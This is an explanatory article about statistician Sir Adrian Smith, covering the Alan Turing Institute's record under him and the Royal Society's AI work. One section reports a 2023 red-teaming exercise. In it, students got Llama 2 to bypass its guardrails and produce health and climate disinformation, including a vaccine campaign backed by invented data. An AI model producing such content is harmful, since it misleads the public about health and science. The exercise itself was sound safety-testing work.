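# Sir Adrian Smith on AI and UK science policy

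## Who is Sir Adrian Smith, and which offices gave him a say in AI policy?

Sir Adrian Smith (born 9 September 1946) is a British statistician who has spent much of his career running universities and research bodies. From 2018 to 2023 he was Director and Chief Executive of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI), where he ran a publicly funded research programme. From 2020 to 2025 he was President of the Royal Society, the country's national academy of sciences, which advises governments on scientific evidence. Neither post let him make law or regulate companies. He held both for nearly three years, including when ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

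### Career

Smith read mathematics at Selwyn College, Cambridge, and took his doctorate at University College London under Dennis Lindley, a pioneer of modern Bayesian statistics. His 1972 thesis was on Bayesian inference for the linear model. Lindley later called him "the brightest student I've ever had", as quoted in *My English teacher thought he could get me into RADA*, a 2014 Statistics Views interview with Smith. Smith was a Fellow and Tutor in Mathematics at Keble College, Oxford, from 1971 to 1974, according to the college's *Sir Adrian Smith Elected President of the Royal Society* (2020). He was professor of statistics and head of mathematics at Nottingham from 1977 to 1990, then moved to Imperial College London, where he again held a chair and headed the department. In 1998 he became Principal of Queen Mary, University of London, and stayed for ten years.

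He had already advised the Ministry of Defence on operational analysis from 1982 to 1987 and the Nuclear Waste Inspectorate on statistics from 1991 to 1998. He told Statistics Views that quantifying the risks of burying nuclear waste was "bread and butter in terms of how I think".

In September 2008 he joined the civil service as director general for science and research. His department soon merged into the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, where he remained until 2012. This post brought him closer to the national research budget than any other he held. The Royal Society (2020), announcing the start of his presidency, credited him with an "instrumental role" in the flat cash settlement that science received in the 2010 spending review. The budget stayed the same in pounds while inflation reduced its value, which counted as a success when most departments were taking cuts. The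 praise comes from a body that had just made him its President, and many people shape a Treasury settlement. Still, his reported role helps to explain why scientific institutions later wanted him to lead them.

When Smith described those four years to Statistics Views, he talked mostly about the difficulty of funding research to solve taxpayers' problems when nobody can say when a given piece of work will produce results, and some of it matters only decades later. A government can make a good case for spending on a cure for cancer, he said, but it would be "completely mad" to say when one will be found. His answer was a mixed portfolio of research, with able people choosing interesting problems and working on them.

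He became Vice-Chancellor of the University of London on 1 September 2012. That year he also took a one-day-a-week post as deputy chair of the UK Statistics Authority, where he chaired the board that oversees the Office for National Statistics. In 2017 he reviewed post-16 mathematics for the Treasury and the Department for Education.

The Alan Turing Institute appointed Smith as its director in 2018. Its chair, Howard Covington, gave Smith's experience of "working with and within government" as one of his reasons, in a statement carried in the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Adrian Smith appointed to lead UK’s Alan Turing Institute*. Smith had been president of the Royal Statistical Society from 1995 to 1997, and the society's executive director, Hetan Shah, expected the appointment to give statistics a central place in the institute's data science, as the society reported in *Former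 RSS president appointed director of Alan Turing Institute*. Smith had already named the place of statistics in a world of "Big Data" as the main challenge facing his profession in 2014.

He started at the institute in September 2018. The directorship led to further advisory work, including a seat on the AI Council, the expert committee that advised the government on AI from 2019. In March 2019 the science minister, Chris Skidmore, asked him for independent advice on how to design UK funding schemes for European and international research, as the government announced in *Professor Sir Adrian Smith appointed to provide advice* (2019).

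The Fellows of the Royal Society then elected him President in a ballot that its Council confirmed on 5 May 2020 (Royal Society, 2020). He took office on 30 November 2020 while remaining at the Turing Institute. His five-year term at the institute was due to end in September 2023, according to Research Professional News' *Royal Society president Adrian Smith approaching end of five-year term*, so the two posts overlapped for at least two years and nine months. Jean Innes succeeded him at the institute, and Sir Paul Nurse at the Royal Society on 1 December 2025.

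### Statistical work

Smith made his name in Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a measure of how strongly the evidence supports a belief. Analysts start with a prior distribution, which describes what they know about a quantity before seeing the data. Following Bayes's theorem, they multiply the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the quantity. They then rescale the result to get the posterior distribution, which describes the updated belief.

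In 1972 Lindley and Smith, in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, applied this to the common problem of estimating many similar quantities at once. Their example is a field trial that measures the yields of several crop varieties. The usual method, least squares, estimates each variety's yield by its measured yield, without using the others' yields. Lindley and Smith argued that those yields are usually informative too. If an analyst has no reason beforehand to expect any variety to do better than another, swapping the variety labels should not change the prior. Statisticians call this property exchangeability, and Lindley and Smith took it from the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, whose treatise Smith helped translate into English.

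An exchangeable prior leads to a model with levels. Each measurement varies around the true value for its group, and the true values themselves vary around a common mean. Write y for a group's measurement, σ² for the variance of that measurement, μ for the common mean and τ² for the variance of the true values around it. With normal distributions, and with μ known, the estimate for the group is

(y/σ² + μ/τ²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

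and its variance is 1 ÷ (1/σ² + 1/τ²). The estimate is a weighted average, in which the less variable source of information gets the larger weight.

A school's pupils might average 70 on a test, where the measured mean has a variance of 25. If true school means vary around 60, also with a variance of 25, then the measured mean and the overall mean each have a weight of 1/25, or 0.04, and the estimate is halfway between them, at 65. Its variance is 1/0.08, or 12.5, half that of the measurement alone. If the school had tested fewer pupils and its mean had a variance of 100, the weights would be 0.01 and 0.04, and the estimate would be 62. The adjustment is larger for more extreme results. With the original variances, a measured mean of 90 would give an estimate of 75, and a measured mean of 62 would give 61.

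In practice the analyst does not know that the common mean is 60. Lindley and Smith therefore added a further level to the model, a prior for the common mean. When little is known about that mean, the average of all the groups replaces it in the formula. They acknowledged that the result beats least squares on average squared error only if the true values are not much more spread out than the analyst assumed. In the school example, with the common mean estimated from the data, the true variance between schools would have to exceed 75, three times the assumed figure, before least squares had the lower error.

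The assumption of exchangeability can also be plainly wrong, for example when some varieties in a trial are controls and others are experimental. Lindley and Smith saw it as a strength that the Bayesian method forces the analyst "to make, and to expose, the assumptions". They also wrote that they knew of "no reasoned argument against the Bayesian position".

The difficulty was calculating the posterior. The school example needs only arithmetic, but in a model with many unknowns, the posterior for any one of them requires an integral over all the others, and often that integral has no formula. Statisticians had to use specialised numerical approximations, which made realistic Bayesian models impractical for most people with data to analyse.

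Gelfand and Smith (1990), in *Sampling-Based Approaches to Calculating Marginal Densities*, offered a way round this with a method called Gibbs sampling. A computer gives every unknown an arbitrary starting value. It then draws a new value for each unknown in turn, from its distribution given the current values of all the others, and repeats the cycle. After enough cycles, the values behave like draws from the full posterior, and a plot of the draws for one unknown approximates the distribution that the analyst could not calculate directly.

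Gelfand and Smith credited the sampler to Stuart and Donald Geman, who introduced it formally in 1984, and noted that W. K. Hastings had developed essentially the same idea in 1970. Researchers in image processing, neural networks and expert systems were already using it. Gelfand and Smith showed that it also suited ordinary statistical problems, where they thought others had overlooked it. They claimed only that it was simple enough for non-experts, not that it was faster than numerical analysis in expert hands.

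One of their tests used failure records for ten pump systems, from one with five failures in about 94,000 hours to another with 22 in about 10,500. Each pump had its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution, much as in the 1972 model. After ten cycles, estimates built from only ten draws were hardly distinguishable from the exact answer, even for the two pumps they had picked as the hardest cases. This was a small problem, and they warned that deciding when to stop the sampler in a large one still needed work. The method spread anyway, and Oliver says in *It’s important for Statistics to maintain its identity*, an interview with Alan Gelfand, that the paper "revolutionized Bayesian computing".

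### The Alan Turing Institute and its funders

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) created the institute in 2015. Eight more universities joined in 2018, the year Smith arrived. According to *Alan Turing Institute*, the institute's own profile on The Conversation, it began with data science alone and added AI in 2017 on a government recommendation. It is legally a charity and a not-for-profit company, separate from government. As chief executive, Smith answered to its board of trustees, which Covington chaired until 2022 and Doug Gurr chaired after him.

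The government provided £42 million for the institute's first five years, and each founding university contributed £5 million. EPSRC was the main funder throughout Smith's time there. It is one of the research councils within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research. Since 2023, UKRI has been funded by and answered to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Before that, its sponsor was the business department, the successor to the one in which Smith had been director general.

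As well as funding the institute, EPSRC is a member of the joint venture and manages the institute's five-yearly review on behalf of UKRI, as EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) explains. The founding universities had a strong position in the institute's governance throughout Smith's time there. Only after he left did the institute revise its constitution, with their agreement, to gain more autonomy and a more varied board. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) describes that change and a new award of £100 million over five years, the first multi-year settlement since 2015. The institute had no such settlement in the later part of Smith's term. For 2021/22, EPSRC awarded it £10 million for that year alone.

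### The Royal Society and its President

The Royal Society dates from 1660 and has a Royal Charter. According to its *Governance* page, it is a registered charity with around 295 staff, and its governing body is a Council that the Fellows elect from among themselves. The Fellows are scientists, engineers and technologists. Existing Fellows elect new ones, and they elected Smith in 2001. He therefore headed a self-governing membership body, and no minister had appointed him.

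The President's formal powers are modest. Under the statutes the Royal Society (2024) published during Smith's term, he chairs the trustees and the Council, which has 20 to 24 members. The Council decides by simple majority, and the chair has a second vote in a tie. The President may also attend any meeting in the Society, call for the papers of any committee and summon a special meeting of the Fellowship. An Executive Director employs the staff, under the general direction of the President, the other officers and the Council.

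Council decides the Royal Society's policy. According to the Royal Society's *Science Policy Committee* page, a standing committee of Council "determines and directs" the Society's work on science policy. Council must consider and approve every policy document before it is issued in the Society's name. A President who wanted the Society to take a particular line on AI would have to persuade his colleagues. In October 2025 the Society issued statutes that went further and reserved all "novel, risky or contentious matters" for Council (Royal Society, 2025), though by then Smith had less than two months left in office.

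The approval rule applies to policy documents. It does not cover newspaper interviews or, on a plain reading, the President's annual address to the Fellows at their Anniversary Meeting. Smith could use both to speak about AI without first seeking Council's approval.

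## What did the Alan Turing Institute do under him, and how was it judged?

### Growth and projects

When Smith arrived, the institute had 13 university partners. By March 2023 its community included 38 universities, eight strategic partners and well over 500 researchers, according to *Turing 2.0*, the strategy it published that month. The strategic partners included the drug company Roche, the consultancy Accenture and the UK's defence and intelligence agencies.

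The institute's core public funding was small relative to its network. According to EPSRC's five-year review, it was about £15 million a year by the end of Smith's term and covered rent, executives, legal and IT services and part of the research. The institute had to fund much of its research with money from companies, charities, government departments or competitive grants. It worked on several hundred projects in five years.

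One of them, Project Bluebird, grew out of a Data Study Group, a short event at which researchers work on an outside organisation's problem. This problem came from NATS, which runs air traffic control over the UK. The review panel cited Bluebird as delivering the world's first AI system able to control a section of airspace in live trials. The panel gave no figures from any trial, so its description is weak evidence of how well the system performed.

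During the pandemic the institute set up a health data lab with the Royal Statistical Society, of which Smith was a former president. The lab brought together experts from across the UK to develop statistical and machine-learning methods for answering the government's questions about COVID-19. The panel thought the lab had clearly made an impact, and listed it among the work that ordinary research grants could not easily have supported.

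IceNet has the most specific results. Researchers from the institute and the British Antarctic Survey trained this neural network to forecast Arctic sea ice up to six months ahead. According to the review, it was more accurate than traditional methods and used 2,000 times less computing.

The institute's ethics researchers probably had the widest influence on government. In 2019 they published guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector, and by the institute's own count, a dozen government departments had put it into practice. Guidance on explaining AI-assisted decisions followed in 2020. Staff and university researchers did all this work. Smith was responsible for the institute's strategy and management, which received most of the later criticism.

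### A part in national policy

Smith also had a say in policy through the AI Council. In January 2021 the Council published its *AI Roadmap*, which made 16 recommendations to the government and called for a national AI strategy. The government published one that September, with plans to invest for the long term, spread the benefits of AI across all sectors and regions, and govern the technology effectively. The Council produced the roadmap collectively, so it is hard to tell which of its ideas were Smith's.

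While the government was preparing its strategy, the Royal Statistical Society Data Science and AI Section, a group of practitioners, called the plans "out of step with the needs of the nation's technical community". It asked whether ministers had sought the views of people who built AI systems for a living. The group made a similar complaint about the institute two years later.

As part of the national strategy, the institute launched the AI Standards Hub in 2022 with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. Technical standards set out agreed ways of doing things, such as how a company should manage its AI systems, and international committees write many of them. The hub helps British companies, regulators and civil society groups follow and contribute to that work.

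*Turing 2.0* was Smith's last big decision as director. It reorganised research around three "grand challenges": health, environment and sustainability, and defence and national security. The institute chose them by asking whether the problem mattered to society or the economy, whether AI could transform the field, and whether the UK had some advantage in it. It reasoned that it had to concentrate its work because other countries could spend far more. The institute would still do fundamental research that supported the challenges, but it thought the research councils were better placed to decide where other fundamental research should happen.

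In his foreword to the institute's strategy, Smith wrote that the institute wanted to direct the AI revolution towards "some of the thorniest challenges we face as a society". The strategy focused on applying AI and was published four months after ChatGPT had drawn the world's attention to changes in the technology itself.

### The charge of missing language models

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. No British public body had built anything comparable, and in spring 2023 critics began to ask what the Alan Turing Institute had been doing.

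Martin Goodson, who ran the company Evolution AI and was active in the Royal Statistical Society's AI section, published a post headed "The Alan Turing Institute has failed to develop modern AI in the UK". According to the Royal Statistical Society Data Science and AI Section's *June Newsletter*, the post drew attention to the lack of government support for people working on open-source AI and reached the front page of Hacker News, a technology forum. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), by the technology writer Alex Chalmers, quotes Goodson as calling the institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK".

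On 13 June 2023 the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague made a similar case to a larger audience. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed a new national AI laboratory. They wrote that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge of international AI developments" and that its functions "should be wound down", Times Higher Education reported. They also argued that official advisers had overlooked language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines, because the latest AI strategies of the institute, the University of Cambridge and the government made "little to no mention" of these models or of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

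*Turing 2.0* supports them. The 66-page strategy uses the phrase "large language models" once, in a sentence about their versatility. It mentions ChatGPT twice and "foundation models", the wider class of large general-purpose models that includes language models, also twice. It never mentions artificial general intelligence, and Smith's foreword mentions none of these. Quantum computing is its example of an emerging technology that the institute meant to watch. The institute did promise to expand its research on subjects of national significance, "for example foundation models", but set no budget or target. It had spent months preparing the strategy, and ChatGPT may have arrived late in the drafting, but GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that the strategy also names, had been available since 2020.

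The AI Council, on which Smith sat, wrote officials a memo about language models, so a word count cannot settle whether anyone had warned the government. The memo must date from January 2023 or earlier, because it refers to a meeting planned for that month. It describes a Foundation Model programme at the institute that had already been talking to public and private partners. That work pointed to a need for a large computing resource, research on how to build language models, doctoral training and a way to involve start-ups.

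The memo is evidence that the institute had not ignored the subject. It is weaker evidence against Blair and Hague's point about timing, because the Council may have written it in response to ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022.

A shortage of money is a good explanation for the absence of a British ChatGPT. The Royal Statistical Society section's newsletter put OpenAI's losses while developing ChatGPT at $540 million, many times the institute's annual core grant. Smith made a similar point to a Lords committee in 2025, saying that frontier AI research needs vast computing power. But Goodson was complaining about support for open-source AI, which could be cheap. The same newsletter included instructions for adapting a model with 30 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. Lack of money is therefore a poorer explanation for the institute's low standing among practitioners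 who worked with open models.

By September 2023 the institute was giving language models more public attention. It sent a House of Lords inquiry a long response drawn from its own researchers (Alan Turing Institute, 2023). Smith's successor, Jean Innes, gave evidence in person on 12 September (Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023).

### The five-year review

While this argument went on, EPSRC was reviewing the institute to decide whether to keep funding it. Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired a panel of six other external members and an adviser from EPSRC. Between May and December 2023 they read the institute's documents and interviewed about 60 people, including Smith. UKRI's auditors examined the institute's governance and spending at the same time.

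The panel, though described as independent, had some ties to the institute. Two of its six members worked at the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, one of the institute's partners. EPSRC's adviser, Kedar Pandya, was also the official responsible for acting on the findings. The panel still criticised both EPSRC and the institute.

The panel found "strong evidence" of high-quality research and praised the institute's software engineers in particular. Companies and foreign researchers valued the institute as a single point of entry to British universities. Academics in Britain were more divided. Some saw the institute as a rival for grants, and some thought a single university could have done parts of its research, though others told the panel the opposite.

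The panel's five main concerns were governance, putting the strategy into practice, relations with the rest of the UK's AI community, financial management, and operational effectiveness. The panel recommended five more years of core funding, at no less than £15 million a year, if the institute met four conditions.

| Condition | What the institute had to produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A new constitution that moved control away from the founding universities | December 2024 |
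| Strategy | A clear account of what *Turing 2.0* involved and what it should achieve | March 2024 |
| Implementation | A timetable, performance measures, and a list of activities to start, change or stop | March 2024 |
| Finance | A five-year plan for income and spending | March 2024 |

EPSRC's later five-year award works out at £20 million a year, a third more than the minimum, so the funder evidently still thought the institute worth funding. The review never mentions language models or ChatGPT, so it neither upheld nor rejected the criticism that had most damaged the institute's reputation.

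### Structure and management

Several of the faults the panel described predated Smith. The founding agreement involved the trustees in operational decisions and gave each of them a veto, which made change slow and difficult. The founding universities kept their strong position even after they stopped contributing core funds, which the panel found "hard to justify". It advised UKRI not to reuse the model without understanding its consequences.

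The panel called EPSRC's single-year awards detrimental because the institute could not commit to longer programmes without taking on serious risk. Neither the government nor UKRI had ever settled what a "national institute" was supposed to do.

People who knew the institute well have given similar explanations. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist involved from 2014, recalled in *Ten Years of Turing* (Crowcroft, 2025) that the founders had pushed competing universities to cooperate but offered them too little money to change how they behaved. Chalmers (2025) blamed the 2010–15 coalition government, which in his view had handed science policy to universities, research councils and other interests. Smith had worked for that government but left two years before ministers decided to create the institute.

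Management was responsible for other failings. The institute published *Turing 2.0* without explaining which existing projects would end or what results it expected. Many of the strategy's targets are promises to "explore", "scope" or "map" something. The panel received no financial projections for the following five years and found it hard to see how the institute had used its core grant. The institute had no single process for checking the quality of advice and software issued under its name, and potential partners often could not tell whom to approach.

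The funding auditors gave only "limited assurance", because staff had not filled in timesheets consistently. The auditors could not rely on the salary costs the institute charged to UKRI for people who split their time between projects. They also complained about overheads and accounting methods, but in both cases the institute was following arrangements that EPSRC had agreed or advised. Its published accounts for 2022–23 had passed their normal audit.

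Smith had run the institute for four and a half years when *Turing 2.0* came out, so it is fair to hold him responsible for the missing delivery plan. Annual funding partly excuses the missing financial projections, but not the timesheets. Governance is harder to judge. Innes reported by March 2024 that the institute had rewritten its constitution, nine months ahead of the deadline. Reform was therefore possible, but EPSRC had by then made its funding conditional on reform, and Smith had no such power over the founding universities.

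Smith's own explanation concerns the funders. In the Science and Technology Committee's *One-off evidence session with Sir Adrian Smith* (9 September 2025), Baroness Neville-Jones asked him what the difficulty with UKRI was, and he replied, "In my view, UKRI never properly owned AI strategically." He said that as director he had "an umbilical cord to one of the research councils, the EPSRC", although AI mattered just as much in medicine and the environment.

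The review partly supports this. Two of the three grand challenges, health and the environment, lay largely outside EPSRC's field, and people told the panel they could not see how *Turing 2.0* would fit with the plans of other research councils. UKRI's auditors wanted EPSRC to consider how the institute could work with AI programmes elsewhere in UKRI. But Smith did not mention the trustees' vetoes, the financial records or the strategy's lack of detail, and the next question was about government departments.

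### The institute after Smith

In December 2024, despite the new constitution and the longer funding settlement, scores of staff signed a letter saying they had lost confidence in the leadership. The following spring Innes announced that the institute would close or hand over almost a quarter of its 101 projects, according to a press report carried in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. At that stage the institute still planned to concentrate on Smith's three challenges.

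The government wanted a sharper change. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute that "defence and national security projects should form a core" of its activities (UKTN, 2025). Chalmers, in UnHerd, took the letter as an instruction to close most other research. In August, staff complained to the Charity Commission, alleging a toxic internal culture. By mid-September Innes had resigned and Kyle had lost his post in a reshuffle, but the institute looked set to continue its shift towards defence, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025).

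UKRI then commissioned another independent review and announced the results in April 2026. Like the 2023 panel, the reviewers found clear evidence of scientific excellence, but concluded that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. They recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, to replace the three challenges Smith had launched. They also wanted the institute to bring back outside scientific advice and to agree on a way to measure value for money with EPSRC, the council Smith thought it had been too closely tied to. UKRI gave the institute and its incoming chief executive until September 2026 to draw up a plan, which independent assessors would then examine.

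## What did the Royal Society do about AI during his presidency?

Before Smith became President, the Royal Society published a report on machine learning in 2017 and held public lectures on AI in 2018. During his term, working groups of Fellows and outside experts produced reports on online misinformation, techniques for protecting privacy, and AI in scientific research. The report on AI in scientific research was the Society's main statement on AI in those years, and Smith was not a member of the group that produced it. He spoke for the work in public and attended the UK's AI Safety Summit as the Society's President.

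### Misinformation and privacy

In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared, the Society published *The Online Information Environment*, on how the internet affects people's understanding of science. Its working group concluded that making platforms remove false scientific content would probably do little to reduce the harm. Removal could drive the material to places where fewer people would challenge it, and the scientific consensus is sometimes wrong. The group preferred to slow the spread of such content and help people check it.

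A year later, the Society published a report on privacy enhancing technologies, ways of analysing sensitive data without exposing it. Hospitals can, for instance, train a shared AI model while each keeps its patients' records on its own computers. The report's main finding was that these methods could make a lot of data available for research and public services, but that few organisations knew enough about them to use them.

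### The week before the AI Safety Summit

The UK government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI models with other governments and the companies building them. It first consulted through six partner organisations, including the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*. Smith had recently stepped down from the institute.

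The Society's official meeting took place on 25 October. The delegates included Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, and Alison Noble, an Oxford professor of biomedical engineering and a Vice President of the Society. Smith wrote on the Society's website the next month that they had tried to identify near-term risks and judge how likely each was. In a diary published by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a participant recalled sitting with the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and the head of UKRI, Ottoline Leyser, to imagine the risks AI could pose to science.

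In the afternoon the Society and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that audits AI systems, ran a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to make a system misbehave. According to the Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* (2024), 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science took part. They had a few hours to try to get Llama 2, a language model Meta had released that July, to produce scientific disinformation despite its guardrails.

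TIME reported that participants got Llama 2 to generate claims that ducks could absorb air pollution and that garlic could help prevent COVID-19, along with libellous claims about a climate scientist. An expert on dengue fever got it to write a campaign, supported by made-up data, urging all children to have the dengue vaccine, which is unsuitable for people who have never had the disease. Meta had sent an observer and said it would use the findings to strengthen its guardrails. But anyone could already run Llama 2 without Meta's oversight, so better guardrails in later versions would not affect the copies already in circulation.

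These examples come without a success rate, and they do not show that the model's falsehoods were more persuasive than what a determined person could write alone. They also concern a single model from 2023, which newer ones have long since replaced. In *Anniversary Day Address 2024 from President of the Royal Society, Adrian Smith*, Smith (2024) told the Fellows that the exercise had shown how easy it was to get round the guardrails of large language models, but did not mention that the students had tested only one model.

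That evening the Society held a public panel, which it described as independent of the government and outside the official preparations. The Royal Society's *Science x AI Safety* (2023) lists speakers including the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft and people from Human Rights Watch, the trade union Unite and the AI company Stability AI. Computer Weekly reported that the panel discussed the recent emphasis on existential risk.

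The next day the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, set out his own plans at the Society's London home. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, announced a government AI Safety Institute to test new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. He also said he would propose an international expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of AI science. He said the UK would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The Society hosted the speech, but the decisions in it were the government's. In February 2025 the next government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias.

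### What the summit took from the Society

Smith attended the summit and wrote afterwards that the Society's meeting had "fed into discussions" there. The evidence for this is limited. In the chair's summary, the UK Government named the Society among the hosts of useful earlier conversations, which confirms that the meeting was part of the preparations but does not link any particular conclusion to it. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* included a session on election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. These topics overlap with the near-term risks that interested the Society, but an AI summit in 2023 would probably have covered them anyway.

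Smith was also pleased that President Biden's executive order on AI stressed red teaming and privacy-enhancing technologies. Biden signed it on 30 October, five days after the exercise, too soon for the exercise to have shaped it.

The European Union and 28 countries, including the UK, the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The Society then responded jointly with the UK's three other national academies in the *UK national academies joint statement on the UK's AI Safety Summit*, published by the Royal Academy of Engineering. The academies called for systems to deal with the immediate effects of AI on people's lives and the "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". They argued that neglecting near-term risks could erode trust and put people off useful technology. They also wanted the public to have a meaningful part in decisions from the outset. Smith took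 a more sceptical tone in his own post, warning that hype about existential risk could distract from known problems.

### *Science in the Age of AI*

The Society published *Science in the Age of AI* on 28 May 2024. Noble chaired the report's nine-member working group. Five members, including Noble, came from British universities, two from companies (Siemens and Microsoft Research), one from a Max Planck institute in Germany and one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

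Chowdhury (2024), the Society's head of data policy, listed the evidence behind it in *AI in research*. The Society conducted more than 30 interviews and held five roundtables, on subjects including reproducibility, climate science and language models. It also drew on the safety meeting and the red-teaming exercise of October 2023, and on workshops in Washington and Beijing. It commissioned a classification of AI techniques, a historical review and a study of patents. More than 100 scientists took part in all. This gave the group a wide range of informed opinion, but interviews and roundtables cannot measure how common a problem is. The workshops ended in November 2023 and the patent data in 2021, so the evidence was already becoming out of date in a fast-moving field.

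The group found AI in use across every field of science and engineering. It expected language models to speed up routine work such as coding, translation and sorting through unstructured data. Its main worry was that other scientists often could not check the results of AI-based studies. To repeat one, a second team needs the data, the code, details of the software and hardware, and enough computing power to run the model. Researchers often don't document these details, and doing so does little for their careers.

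A study can also be repeatable and still wrong. The group cited a 2023 paper by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan on "leakage", which happens when information from the data reserved for testing a model gets into its training. The model then does better on the test than it does on new cases. Kapoor and Narayanan found this error in 17 fields.

Opacity is a separate difficulty, because a researcher may be able to rerun a model and get the same output without being able to explain how the model reached it. In the Royal Society's *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), Noble said that scientists should treat AI "almost like a scientific peer" whose insights they would expect to verify for themselves, but that current AI studies did not always allow this. When a company owns the model, commercial secrecy can also hide its training data and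 methods.

Companies also own much of the computing power that the most demanding methods need. The group thought this made it harder for researchers outside industry to compete, or even to check industry's results. The Royal Society's *Executive summary* names Alphabet, Siemens, IBM and Samsung as firms with considerable influence across science and engineering. It puts China's share of the patent landscape at about 62 per cent. That figure mostly reflects the number of filings, and the same review found that the United States led on the value of patents.

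The group also saw pressure on researchers to be "good at AI" rather than "good at science", and feared that funders and scientists would choose fashionable methods over sounder ones.

The Royal Society's *Recommendations* are addressed to different groups:

| Who should act | What they should do | Some of the suggested steps |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, research funders and AI developers | Improve access to essential AI infrastructure | Share computing power and data; measure and limit the environmental cost |
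| Funders and AI developers | Make AI tools for research accessible and usable | Teach AI and data skills in every field; pay for research on making models easier to understand |
| Research funders and scientific communities | Ensure that AI-based research follows open science principles | Ask for reproducibility checklists in grant applications; give career credit for publishing datasets and failed results |
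| Scientific communities | Build the capacity to oversee AI in science and ensure its ethical use | Classify AI risks field by field; train scientists in ethics and red teaming |

None of these recommendations includes a cost or a deadline. The group pointed to proposals for regional computing hubs similar to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European countries share. But it left the provision of high-performance computing outside the report's scope, so the report does not specify how much the government would need to buy to follow the first recommendation.

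The third recommendation has a different weakness, which is that funders and journals can set conditions on the research they fund or publish but can't make a company disclose how it trained a model. The group did suggest mandating the responsible release of training data, benchmarks and methods from industry-led research, which was probably its most forceful suggestion. But it addressed this only to "relevant policy makers", as one of several things they might consider, so nobody in particular was responsible for carrying it out.

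Openness can also conflict with safety. Publishing a model lets other scientists examine it but also lets anyone misuse it, as the students had just done with Llama 2. The group acknowledged the conflict and favoured releasing models gradually with safeguards, but said the question needed further work.

The report was mostly well received. Research Professional News' *Royal Society report calls for balanced approach to AI* (2024) presented it as an attempt to weigh opportunities against risks. In its notice *UK Royal Society Report on Science and AI*, the Coalition for Networked Information, an American association concerned with digital scholarship, said the report overlapped considerably with recent American reports but was wider ranging, with a bit more on generative AI. The Society and UNESCO held an event on AI and open science in Paris on 6 June, according to the Royal Society's *Science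 in the age of AI* web page. Google DeepMind cited the report that November in its essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024).

### Government policy since the report

In his speech at the Society, Sunak had promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer that researchers, businesses and government could all use. In August 2024, just over two months after the report came out, the new Labour government went against its first recommendation by shelving the planned machine in Edinburgh to save money. The government revived the project in June 2025. Many scientists and companies had objected to the cancellation, so the Society's recommendation was at most one of several influences on the revival.

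The UK Government's *AI for Science Strategy* followed in November 2025, Smith's last month as President. Ministers agreed with the Society that AI was transforming research but saw a different danger, a "profound risk" that British institutions would fall behind if the country moved too slowly. Blair and Hague had made a similar argument in another paper earlier that year, calling the use of AI in research "an economic and strategic imperative". The working group had been more concerned that scientists would adopt the tools faster than they could check the results. A government could act on both concerns by paying for computing and attaching conditions about openness to its use, but the two conflict when money or time is short.

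### The forums of 2024

On 11 and 12 June 2024, two weeks after publishing its report, the Society hosted a forum on the same subject with the US National Academy of Sciences. Noble co-chaired it. The summary, the National Academy of Sciences' *An inflection point for scientific research*, came out more than a year later. Smith and his American counterpart, Marcia McNutt, signed the preface, explaining that the organisers had wanted observations and ideas, not formal conclusions.

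Noble presented the Society's report alongside one from President Biden's council of science advisers, which Maria Zuber and the mathematician Terence Tao introduced. The two reports had much in common, including support for wider access to computing and for results that outsiders can test. The American advisers had an advantage because they wrote mainly for the President and federal agencies, who could act on their recommendations, while the Society had to persuade many separate funders, universities, journals and companies.

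Several speakers discussed what scientists should do when they cannot explain a model. Victoria Stodden, of the University of Southern California, argued that they should put more effort into verifying results against well-defined benchmarks, with data and computing steps that others can inspect. John Moult described an existing example from protein research, a regular competition he co-founded in which teams predict the structures of proteins and organisers compare the predictions with experimental results. The competition showed that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, was accurate. Because people outside the company had set the test, biologists could trust the model for many purposes without fully understanding how it worked.

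Xiaoxuan Liu, a clinician scientist in Birmingham, reported that only a small fraction of studies comparing AI with health professionals at reading medical images met high standards. Fewer than 5 per cent of skin cancer datasets recorded skin colour, so researchers using the rest could not tell whether a model worked equally well for all skin colours.

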